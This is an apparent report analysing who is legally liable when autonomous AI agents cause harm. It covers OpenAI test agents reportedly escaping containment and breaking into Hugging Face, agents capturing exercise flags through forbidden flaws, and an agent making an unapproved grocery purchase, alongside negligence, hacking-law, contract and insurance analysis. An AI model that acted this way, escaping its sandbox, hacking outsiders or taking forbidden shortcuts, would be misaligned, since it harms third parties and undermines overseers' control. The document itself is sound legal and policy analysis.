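The agent in the Medicare intrusion couldn't have been a criminal suspect, even if someone had reported the intrusion as a crime, because an AI agent has no legal personality. It can't own money, pay damages or go to prison, so the law has to find a person or company to hold responsible for what it did. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, quotes Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, on who is likely to be sued: "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company."

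### Which company?

The developer is the most obvious party to hold liable, according to experts consulted by The Indian Express. The developer trained the model and usually knows the most about how it behaves. In July, OpenAI was also the operator, so it can't blame a customer for running its agents carelessly.

When the developer and the operator are separate, the operator may carry much of the blame because it chose the agent's task and access. If a retailer's agent leaks the customer table after reading a planted email, customers could argue that the retailer should never have let one agent both read strangers' messages and send out private data. If a manager's careless order caused the leak, the case is more familiar, because employers are normally liable for their employees' carelessness at work. The agent isn't an employee, so if it caused the leak by taking a forbidden shortcut, customers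 would probably have to show that someone at the retailer or the developer was at fault.

A user who deliberately directs an agent to steal data is responsible in much the same way as someone who steals it by hand. The developer is harder to blame in that case, particularly if several parties have modified an open model since its release. A user who asks a harmless question has done nothing obviously wrong, even if the agent breaks into a website to answer it.

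When a contractor evaluates an AI agent, victims could sue the contractor as well as the developer. The company that Meta's model hacked could sue both Meta and Irregular, the contractor that Meta blamed, and Meta and Irregular could then sue each other. One expert compared this to a homeowner suing a shop over a faulty product and the shop then pursuing the manufacturer.

The breached company may also face legal action. Customers could sue it for failing to protect their data, shareholders could sue if its value fell, and US authorities have acted against companies that misrepresented their security before a breach. Hugging Face could therefore have a claim against OpenAI and face claims from its own users over the same attack. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue OpenAI.

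### Negligence, applied to the Hugging Face attack

Most civil claims would rest on negligence. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused them an injury the law recognises.

People and companies in California have a duty to take ordinary care not to injure others, but the state's courts are cautious about applying it to purely financial losses. In 2019, the state's supreme court held that businesses near a huge gas leak couldn't recover lost income in negligence, because the leak hadn't injured them or damaged their property. OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face likewise lost only staff time and money. Hugging Face could reply that the agents entered its own machines and ran code on them, and that it was the target of the attack, not a bystander. Hugging Face seems to have the stronger argument,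 but it would still have to persuade a court that this kind of intrusion counts as property damage.

**Breach.** A well-known test comes from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand. A precaution is due if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*. Suppose that replacing OpenAI's package service with a sealed, read-only copy would have cost $500,000, and that an intrusion would do $20 million of damage:

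- if *P* = 1%, the expected loss is 0.01 × $20 million = $200,000, less than the precaution costs
- if *P* = 10%, the expected loss is 0.1 × $20 million = $2 million, four times what the precaution costs

These amounts are invented, but they show why the argument would be mainly about how likely an intrusion looked on July 7, when OpenAI restarted its tests. Staff had already seen agents misuse the service to reach other machines. OpenAI could answer that it had rebuilt the service, that even the software's maker hadn't known of the flaws, and that developers commonly run such tests with filters switched off. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't prove it.

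Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that has sued OpenAI, emphasizes the filters. According to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, LASST alleges that OpenAI disabled the safeguards and then didn't supervise the agents carefully. The second allegation looks more damaging, because a test of hacking ability has to let the model hack but doesn't have to resume while a route to the internet is still open.

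**Causation.** Hugging Face would have to show that the attack wouldn't have happened without OpenAI's failure, and that the connection isn't too remote. OpenAI could blame the maker of the flawed software, the Modal customer that left an application open to the internet, and Hugging Face's own weaknesses. California courts handle such arguments mainly by dividing responsibility. If Hugging Face lost $1 million, and a jury put 75% of the fault on OpenAI, 5% on other companies and 20% on Hugging Face, then Hugging Face would recover $800,000. It could collect all of that from OpenAI, which could then seek $50,000 from the other companies.

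The injury includes the cost of investigating, replacing credentials and rebuilding systems, but nobody has published a figure for it. Delangue doesn't intend to sue, so his company, which has the clearest claim, may never bring it. Users whose private data the agents copied might sue instead, though they would have to show how the copying harmed them.

### "The AI did it"

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, through a decision nobody ordered.

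AB 316 doesn't by itself make anyone liable. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the injury or that others share the blame. OpenAI couldn't use the agents' choice to attack Hugging Face as a defense, but it could argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen that choice, so a great deal depends on what was foreseeable.

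Courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, without requiring it to have predicted each step. OpenAI's own records from May and June are the most important evidence about July, but there was published evidence too. seldo's blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points to the paper that introduced ExploitGym on May 11, some of whose authors worked at OpenAI. In the paper's tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted because the model had captured the other 90 (43%) through a flaw it wasn't supposed to use. This was a clear sign that agents would depart from the assigned method, although using the wrong flaw inside an exercise is very different from breaking into another company.

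Anthropic has a better claim to ignorance in its early cases, which happened before anyone had publicised an incident of this sort. AISI's claim is weaker because its agents attacked strangers' software only days after OpenAI's announcement. Two days after that announcement, the London law firm Mishcon de Reya suggested in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) that the next organisation in OpenAI's position would struggle to claim ignorance.

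An escape is now plainly foreseeable for developers who test hacking ability, but less clearly so for a company whose agent does ordinary office work. The Medicare case shows that a research agent can break into a website, but a retailer could reasonably argue that one case involving a developer's internal model gave it no reason to expect a break-in by its own email assistant. Developers' test reports could weaken this argument. If a developer reports that a model sometimes acts outside its permitted scope when a tool fails, an operator that gives the model broad access has been warned, even if no one there read the report.

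### Hacking without a hacker

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a protected computer without authorisation. "Protected" covers nearly any machine connected to the internet. A victim can also sue, typically by showing losses of at least $5,000 within a year, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists as one of the elements of a civil claim. Hugging Face could easily show losses of that size.

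Intent is much harder. The offences closest to the July attack require the following states of mind:

| Offence | About the access | About the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information without authorisation | Intentional | No damage needed |
| Sending harmful code | Knowingly sends the code | Intentional |
| Recklessly causing damage | Intentional | Reckless |
| Causing damage and loss | Intentional | None |

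In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) focus on the offence of recklessly causing damage. They argue that OpenAI might have disregarded a known risk by giving a highly capable model hacking tasks, disabling its safeguards and leaving it connected to outside networks. But the offence also requires the access itself to be intentional, and OpenAI wanted its agents to stay contained, even if it may have been reckless about whether they would get out.

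Security writer Bruce Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and how the case differs from the Morris worm. In 1988, graduate student Robert Morris released a program that copied itself between computers and disabled many of them. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 although he hadn't meant to cause the damage. He had, however, meant his program to enter other people's computers. A reader replying to Schneier similarly argues that prosecutors could prove Morris's intent, while OpenAI's conduct looks more like recklessness.

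Cohen and colleagues also cite a 2021 case in which a court let a CFAA claim against Porsche go ahead after a remote software update caused unintended damage. The same difference applies, since Porsche deliberately sent the update to its customers' cars.

A prosecutor could try to show that OpenAI knew more than it admits. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's claim that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. If staff knew that agents were breaking into other companies' systems and let them continue, a jury might infer intent. But nothing published shows that anyone at OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face break-in while it was happening.

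The agents' written reasoning doesn't prove legal intent. A human hacker's note about attacking a third party with a leaked token would be close to a confession, but an agent isn't a person in law, and a company doesn't automatically intend whatever its software writes.

A June executive order directs the attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to gain illegal access. Cohen and colleagues say that companies may now face legal exposure that didn't exist a few months earlier. The order may make prosecution more likely, but it can't change the elements of a crime. Cohen and colleagues also advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, including the risks considered and who approved it. Such a record can help rebut a charge of recklessness, but it can also prove that the company knew about the risk if the containment it relied on turns out to be poor.

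#### Britain

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar gap. Its basic offence, in section 1, requires a person to intend to secure unauthorised access, which Mishcon de Reya thinks doesn't describe OpenAI's conduct. Section 3 extends to someone who is reckless about impairing a computer, but only if they know that the act is unauthorised. A developer that carelessly lets an agent escape doesn't know of any unauthorised act at the time. Mishcon de Reya therefore asks whether Britain needs an offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause serious cyber harm.

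### Amazon v. Perplexity

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, considered who "accesses" a website through an AI agent. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. If a user asks it to find a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents weren't welcome and had tried to block them. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit then lifted it.

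Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The court took access to mean gaining entry to a computer system. Perplexity's servers never exchanged data directly with Amazon's servers; only the user's browser did. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person, and the court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). It concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

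The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA uses the same words for crimes and civil claims, so a broad reading of "access" could have made people criminals merely for asking a browser to shop for them.

Technical design mattered a great deal in earlier cases. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) contrasts Comet with Power Ventures, a company that lost to Facebook after directly causing messages to be sent on Facebook's site. By contrast, a court refused to extend the CFAA to a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant did more than that extension, but it still connected to Amazon through the user's own machine.

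OpenAI set the task and ran the agents that accessed Hugging Face in July. Unlike Perplexity, it had no customer who could count as the person using the tool. If an agent is only a tool, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for the person who used it. A weakness in the case against Perplexity is that the access was the user's, even though Perplexity knew that its agent was going to Amazon against Amazon's wishes. The July access was arguably OpenAI's own, but the case against OpenAI is weaker on intent, because it hadn't meant its agents to go to Hugging Face at all.

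An agent that breaks into a system while working for an ordinary user would be the hardest case. Under the court's reasoning, the user might be the one who "accessed" the system, despite asking an innocent question and not intending any access. If the agent ran on the developer's servers and connected from there, the developer might have accessed the system instead, also without intending to. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court declined to decide whether the result would change if a developer had more control over its agent. Cooley reads the opinion as leaving room for the same outcome if an agent has more autonomy.

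The ruling also leaves users with some risk. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the shoppers. According to a footnote in the opinion, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Goldman sees a conflict because websites need to keep out hostile visitors but tend to claim more control than they need.

The decision concerned only the injunction and only "access" under the CFAA and its California counterpart. The judges said they were not settling tort claims. *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Amazon asked the full court in August to reconsider. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026). The rest of the lawsuit continues in the lower court.

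Congress hasn't settled who is liable for shopping agents' mistakes either. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would make large platforms give access to agents that users have authorised, but Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it doesn't specify who bears the loss when an agent goes beyond its instructions. If someone asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that costs far more than expected, the bill leaves open whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the agent's provider should pay.

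### Is an agent a defective product?

Product liability could spare a victim from proving negligence. In many US states, a company that sells an unreasonably dangerous product is liable for the injuries the product causes, even if the company took great care. Victims can also argue that a safer design was available, or that the seller should have warned them.

Courts developed product liability rules for physical goods and have long disagreed about whether software is a product or a service. AI companies have also raised free speech defences. In a case over a teenager's death, the chatbot company Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment bars liability for allegedly harmful speech (argument reproduced in George Mason University course material, 2026). A federal judge refused to dismiss the product claims in that case in May 2025. The speech defence would be weaker for an agent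 that breaks into a server, because the complaint would be about the agent's actions.

Product liability law poses two other difficulties that matter more for agents. It mainly compensates for physical injury and property damage, and most intrusions cause neither in the ordinary sense. It also generally assumes that the defendant sold or distributed the product. OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the July attack, so Hugging Face would have trouble arguing that it was a defective product on the market.

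#### The European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. To help claimants prove their case, a court can order a company to disclose evidence. It may also presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

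Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. Purely financial loss and breaches of privacy aren't enough by themselves to support a claim.

Hugging Face couldn't have used the directive even if the attack had happened in Paris in 2027, because it is a company. The retailer's customers would also struggle to use it, because the agent disclosed their data but didn't destroy it, though they may have a separate claim under data protection law. The directive would fit well if an agent wiped somebody's family photographs. European victims of intrusions into businesses will have to rely on national negligence law, because the European Commission withdrew a separate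 proposal on fault-based AI liability in 2025.

### Two bills in Congress

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has sponsored two bills on this question. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which he announced with the Democrat Chris Murphy on October 1, 2026, is based on hacking law. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which he introduced with the Democrat Richard Durbin a year earlier, is based on product liability and would treat AI systems as products.

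| | AI Agent Accountability Act | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Type of liability | Criminal and civil | Civil |
| Harm covered | Hacking damage or loss | Physical, financial, reputational and some psychological harm |
| When an operator is liable | It knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage | It substantially modifies or intentionally misuses the system, or the developer can't be made to answer |
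| When a developer is liable | It knew or had reason to know of the agent's hacking ability and lacked reasonable safeguards | Careless design or warnings, a broken express warranty, or an unreasonably dangerous defect |

According to MeriTalk, the Hawley–Murphy bill covers an operator that knowingly runs an agent "that recklessly causes" damage. This wording leaves open whose recklessness counts, and an agent that is legally a tool can't be reckless. Hawley's own explanation, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, is clearer: he would make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". On that reading, a retailer would be at risk if it ignored repeated warnings that its agent was probing a supplier's network, but not if it had no reason to expect trouble.

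The developer's half of the bill would remove the main obstacle in the CFAA, which is proving that OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's computers. A prosecutor would need to show only that OpenAI had reason to know what its agents could do and didn't take reasonable precautions. Knowledge would be easy to show, since OpenAI was measuring that ability. To judge the precautions for a test that has to run without filters, a court would presumably look at the sandbox, the monitoring and the response to alerts. It might reasonably conclude that these were inadequate by July 7.

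Of the two, the AI LEAD Act is better suited to misalignment cases, though perhaps unintentionally. Its definition of "design" includes the choice of training data, testing, and "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in" the system. A claimant could argue that OpenAI's training was a design defect because it rewarded agents for leaving their scope. Normally, the claimant would have to show that a reasonable alternative design, such as grading how an agent completed its task, would have reduced the risk. If the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold, the developer would be liable even if it had taken all possible care.

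But the defect must exist "at the time of sale or distribution", which again excludes a model that never left the laboratory. The bill also seems to contradict itself about whether businesses can sue. It defines a claimant as any person, including a company, and lists financial injury as a harm, but the section that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Under that wording, Hugging Face might have to ask an attorney general to sue on its behalf.

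The AI LEAD Act would favor operators. A retailer that gave an agent far too much access would not have modified the model or intentionally misused it, so a court would have to dismiss the claim against the retailer under the Act if the developer was in the case and able to pay. That makes sense when a hidden fault in training caused the harm, but not when the operator's choice of access caused most of it. The Hawley–Murphy bill handles such cases better, at least for hacking.

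Neither bill looks close to passing. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) still described the Hawley–Murphy bill as a proposal on November 9. The Senate sent the AI LEAD Act to its Judiciary Committee in September 2025. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

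### Can there be a crime that nobody intended?

Murphy wants the heads of large AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time", which makes many lawyers uneasy. Keith reports that participants in the October panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent did something unlawful. Prison is for people who did something blameworthy, and an engineer whose sandbox fails for an unforeseen reason may only have been unlucky.

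Supporters can reply that criminal law doesn't always require a person to want the harm. A driver who races through a crowded street doesn't want to hit anyone, but is reckless because they chose to take the risk. An operator makes the same kind of choice if it keeps running an agent after seeing it break out.

This reply works for the part of the Hawley–Murphy bill on operators but less well for the part on developers. Someone who never thought about the risk can still have "had reason to know" of it, and that person was careless. The bill would be fairer if it reserved criminal penalties for people who knew what their agents were likely to do and left carelessness to civil courts.

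A practical objection is that the threat of prosecution would make companies less candid with investigators. OpenAI let METR read its agents' reasoning in August, but its lawyers might well have refused if an executive could have gone to prison because of the transcripts. Protecting companies that report promptly would reduce this problem but also weaken the deterrent.

Most Republicans on the Senate subcommittee that Hawley chairs were more worried about competition. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes Senator Joni Ernst as saying, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China." The White House preferred safety commitments that AI executives signed in September and that President Trump called "morally binding". Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal replied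 that companies could simply stop being morally bound. He has a point, because a breached company can't enforce that kind of promise.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified at the same hearing that criminal law has a role, but rules written for human perpetrators may fail where prosecutors must prove intent. He encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which would make them pay for harm even without proof of fault.

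Strict civil liability looks like the best of these options for intrusions like July's. Hugging Face's engineers had the same work to do whether OpenAI was reckless, careless or unlucky, and OpenAI was in a far better position to prevent the attack. Strict liability would also give developers a reason to look for precautions beyond those that courts have already called reasonable. But damages can't deter a company from taking risks larger than it could pay for, so there is still a case for criminal penalties against people who knowingly take such risks.

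### The lawsuits so far

LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29. The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). The suit relies on California's anti-hacking law and its Unfair Competition Law, according to The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. LASST wants the court to forbid OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to order changes in how the company develops AI.

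The weak point in LASST's case is that the agents never attacked the group. California's anti-hacking law lets the owner of the computer or data sue, so LASST has to rely on the Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to have lost money or property. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, LASST says it had to divert resources to educate regulators and the public about the incident. California courts have accepted diverted staff time as a loss in some cases, but explaining AI dangers to the public is close to LASST's core purpose. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

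California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue even though the state itself wasn't hacked. His complaint, filed in November, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how safely it tests its most powerful models. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, OpenAI will find it harder to call the later incidents unforeseeable. OpenAI replies that every major AI company has had the same problem, and that it has found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face. The first claim could hurt OpenAI in a negligence case, because companies should expect a problem that all of them have had.

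Accusing OpenAI of misleading the public also avoids the question of intent that complicates a CFAA case. Bonta has to show what the company said about its testing and what it knew, which are facts about people.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has gone further and asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. He cites the incidents involving Hugging Face and the Australian website, as well as an attack in May on RubyGems, a registry of software packages. Dickinson Wright says that independent researchers traced the RubyGems attack to OpenAI agents and that OpenAI is investigating. Uthmeier's request also covers matters largely unrelated to agents, such as offering ChatGPT to minors.

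The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation, and 15 other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records about Hugging Face. The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that the California case could lead a judge to order better monitoring. He said it could also bring out a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand documents from the other before trial. If OpenAI and the state settle first, the public may never see those documents.

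## How do contracts and insurance change who pays?

A court decides who must compensate the victim, but the company that loses the case may have a contract or insurance policy that makes someone else pay. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, often including its legal fees. A liability cap limits how much one party to a contract can recover from the other. An exclusion lists losses that an insurer, or a party to a contract, will not pay for.

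### Meta's "solely responsible" clause

On November 9, 2026, Dickinson Wright warned that one of the biggest AI providers was making business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, but didn't name the provider. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* identifies it as Meta. The clause was in an update to the terms for advertisers, Facebook pages and WhatsApp Business accounts. Customers would "assume any and all risks" of Meta's AI features and their output.

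The clause is not in force. Tameez (2026) reports in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* that Meta had postponed the new terms indefinitely by November 5. Southern (2026) reports in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* that the older terms still apply.

But the pause doesn't seem to cover Meta's separate Business AI Terms, which aren't among the four documents Southern lists. Under those terms, customers must indemnify Meta against claims arising from their use of its Business Agents. If a shop's agent misstates the refund policy on WhatsApp, the shop may have to answer the customer's complaint and pay for Meta's legal defence. Meta's terms for Moltbook, its social network for AI agents, similarly make users solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do, according to AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*.

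### What OpenAI and its competitors promise

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users responsible for the actions of Dots, the company's personal agents. Users choose an agent's access and instructions, and they must supervise it in a way that suits the task. They are also responsible for its purchases and must take up any errors with their bank or payment provider.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission in February 2025. The reporter had logged Operator into his grocery account, and OpenAI's safeguard against unapproved purchases failed. Under the current terms, a user in his position would be responsible for the transaction.

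OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older version of its contract, lists security measures that OpenAI promises to take, such as least-privilege access, multi-factor login for employees, and an incident response process. These measures protect OpenAI's service and the customer's data from loss and intruders. If the retailer's agent took a forbidden shortcut and emailed out the customer table, nobody would have broken into OpenAI, so the retailer would struggle to show that OpenAI had breached its security promises. The retailer might have a stronger claim under OpenAI's warranty that the service works broadly as its documentation describes, provided the documentation said that the agent would respect the limits it was given.

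OpenAI agrees to indemnify business customers if an outsider claims that its service infringes intellectual property, such as a copyright. It makes no similar promise for claims that an agent broke into a computer. The May 2025 version of its Services Agreement requires each customer to indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to the customer's applications or content. An agent that a retailer builds on OpenAI's model would probably count as the retailer's application, even if the model caused the damage by taking a shortcut.

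The 2025 wording is also broader. The older contract covered claims about what the customer put into the model. The 2025 version covers claims about "Customer Content", which in the older contract meant both the customer's input and the model's output. A tool call is output, so the change could matter a great deal for agents.

The same agreement caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A retailer that pays $5,000 a month could therefore recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI for most failures. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or indemnities, so the retailer's duty to indemnify OpenAI for its losses has no limit. OpenAI's own indemnity is also unlimited, but it wouldn't cover a break-in. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services, which have had less security auditing.

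OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* cap the company's liability at $1,000 and require the merchant to indemnify it. In Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*, an OpenAI spokesperson says that businesses using the hub release OpenAI from claims arising from their own Business Agent. OpenAI narrowed the original, much broader wording within hours of Digiday's first enquiry.

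Anthropic's general business terms date from June 2025 and were still current in October 2026. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a machine-generated summary, describes mutual indemnities for intellectual property and a right for Anthropic to suspend access without liability. Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, its contract for schools, makes the customer responsible for all activity under the customer's account. xAI also holds business customers responsible for their users.

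### Who pays for a $10 million loss?

Suppose a retailer's AI agent acts outside its authorized scope and costs a third party $10 million. A court assigns 60% of the fault to the developer and 40% to the retailer, the operator. Without a contract between them, the developer ends up paying $6 million and the operator $4 million.

If the operator has given the developer a valid indemnity, the operator pays its own $4 million and reimburses the developer's $6 million, so it bears the whole loss even though the court found it less at fault. An insurer might then pay the $10 million for the operator. But many liability policies don't cover obligations the policyholder took on by contract, so the insurer might pay only the $4 million. If the policy excludes AI, the operator pays everything itself.

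Someone who never signed the contract can still sue the developer. Astris Law's *AI Agent Liability* points out that a vendor's terms don't bind the operator's customers or a regulator either. For example, Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about bereavement fares. According to Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026), a Canadian tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline liable. An airline in that position might recover the money from its supplier, but it still has to compensate the passenger.

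An indemnity is worth only what the company giving it can pay. Suppose the operator has $3 million and no insurance that covers AI. Under rules like California's for financial losses, the stranger can collect the full $10 million from the developer. The developer then recovers $3 million from the operator and bears the other $7 million.

Other places make each defendant pay only its own share. The stranger then gets $6 million from the developer. The operator owes $4 million to the stranger and $6 million to the developer, and if it goes bankrupt, the two might divide its $3 million in proportion to what it owes them:

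- to the stranger: 0.4 × $3 million = $1.2 million
- to the developer: 0.6 × $3 million = $1.8 million

The stranger receives $7.2 million in total. Without the indemnity, it would have received all of the operator's $3 million, for a total of $9 million. The indemnity can therefore cost the stranger $1.8 million even though it doesn't bind the stranger.

| Situation | Developer bears | Operator bears | Insurer bears | Stranger bears |
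|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract or insurance | $6m | $4m | – | $0 |
| Indemnity, insurance covers everything | $0 | $0 | $10m | $0 |
| Indemnity, insurance excludes AI | $0 | $10m | $0 | $0 |
| As above, but operator has $3m and developer is liable for the full loss | $7m | $3m | $0 | $0 |
| As above, but each is liable only for its share | $4.2m | $3m | $0 | $2.8m |

The indemnity may also fail in court. Judges often want clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence, and the $6 million here is the developer's own share of the fault. California law stops a company from using a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. If the clause failed, the split would go back to $6 million and $4 million. National Law Review advises businesses to plan as though such clauses will hold, which is prudent because few public rulings may ever test them.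 OpenAI's agreement, for example, sends disputes with customers to private arbitration.

Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) discusses the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which is in force in 49 US states and lets customers reverse some mistaken electronic transactions if they had no chance to correct the error. A provider can't remove that right with a contract that makes the customer responsible for everything. The rule might help someone whose agent bought unwanted eggs, but not a company whose servers an agent damaged.

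### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the US insurance industry, produced optional generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026.

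Because these exclusions are optional, two retailers with identical agents can have very different protection. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still not cover a break-in by an agent. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and physical damage, which such a break-in usually doesn't cause. Cyber insurance is a closer match, but it often focuses on attacks against the policyholder's own systems. A retailer should ask its insurer whether its policy covers damage its agent does to other people's systems.

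Other insurers saw a market in the same risk. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pay out if an AI tool performs worse than expected. For example, a policy might cover losses after a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Such cover suits a tool that gradually gets worse, but it would be less useful against a rare intrusion, because an agent could do 99.9% of its work correctly and still break into another company.

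The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also launched in 2025, links its insurance for agents to independent testing against its own standard. This gives operators a financial reason to adopt controls that are otherwise voluntary. An insurer could insist on a separate login for each agent, approval before large payments and a working way to stop a run. But the insurer may refuse a claim from an operator that says it has these controls and then lets them lapse. Tests done before the policy starts also can't rule out rare misbehaviour.

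### Insurance modelled on nuclear power

Participants in the October panel that Keith covered discussed making insurance compulsory for catastrophic AI risks, on the model of the Price-Anderson Act. Congress passed the Act in 1957, when private insurers were unwilling to cover the full cost of a nuclear accident. It now works roughly as follows:

1. The operator of each large reactor buys about $500 million of private insurance.
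2. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion.
3. The insurance also covers suppliers and contractors, so victims don't have to work out which company was at fault. After a serious accident, operators give up many of their usual legal defences.
4. In return, the Act caps the industry's total liability, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining losses.

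An AI compensation scheme could guarantee that money was available regardless of how developers and operators had divided the risk in their contracts. Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes no-fault compensation more generally as a "net" that gives victims quick relief without assigning blame. This would suit small losses, which are rarely worth a lawsuit, as well as very large ones.

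The main difficulty is setting the price. Keith reports experts' concerns that AI changes too quickly for past losses to be a good guide, and that different companies' systems may share similar vulnerabilities. Shared weaknesses are a serious problem for insurers, who rely on most policyholders not having losses at the same time. Suppose that 1,000 operators each have a 1% chance per year of a $10 million loss:

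- expected losses per year: 1,000 × 0.01 × $10 million = $100 million
- if the losses are independent, they exceed $200 million in fewer than 1 year in 500
- if all the operators use one model with one hidden flaw, there might be no losses for 99 years and $10 billion in the hundredth

The average loss is $100 million a year in both cases, but an insurer holding $200 million would almost always survive the first and be ruined by the second. A shared pool helps less with AI than with reactors, because the United States has more than 90 large reactors but only about five leading AI developers. If those developers' models shared a weakness, all the contributors could face claims at once.

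Compulsory insurance looks more practical for ordinary intrusions than for catastrophes. If developers had to carry insurance for, say, $50 million of damage to outsiders, a company in Hugging Face's position could recover its costs even from a developer less wealthy than OpenAI. The requirement would work best alongside strict liability, since an insurer doesn't pay until somebody is liable. A cap on total liability like Price-Anderson's is harder to justify for AI, because it would weaken developers' incentive to prevent the largest losses.

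### Does the cloud's division of duties work for agents?

Cloud computing companies divide security work with their customers under the shared responsibility model. The provider protects the buildings, the machines and the software that keeps customers apart. The customer decides who can log in, what is open to the internet and how to protect its data. The provider is at fault if a flaw in its software lets one customer read another's files, but not if a customer leaves its own files open to the public. By this rule, the exposed application that OpenAI's agents took over at Modal in July was the customer's responsibility.

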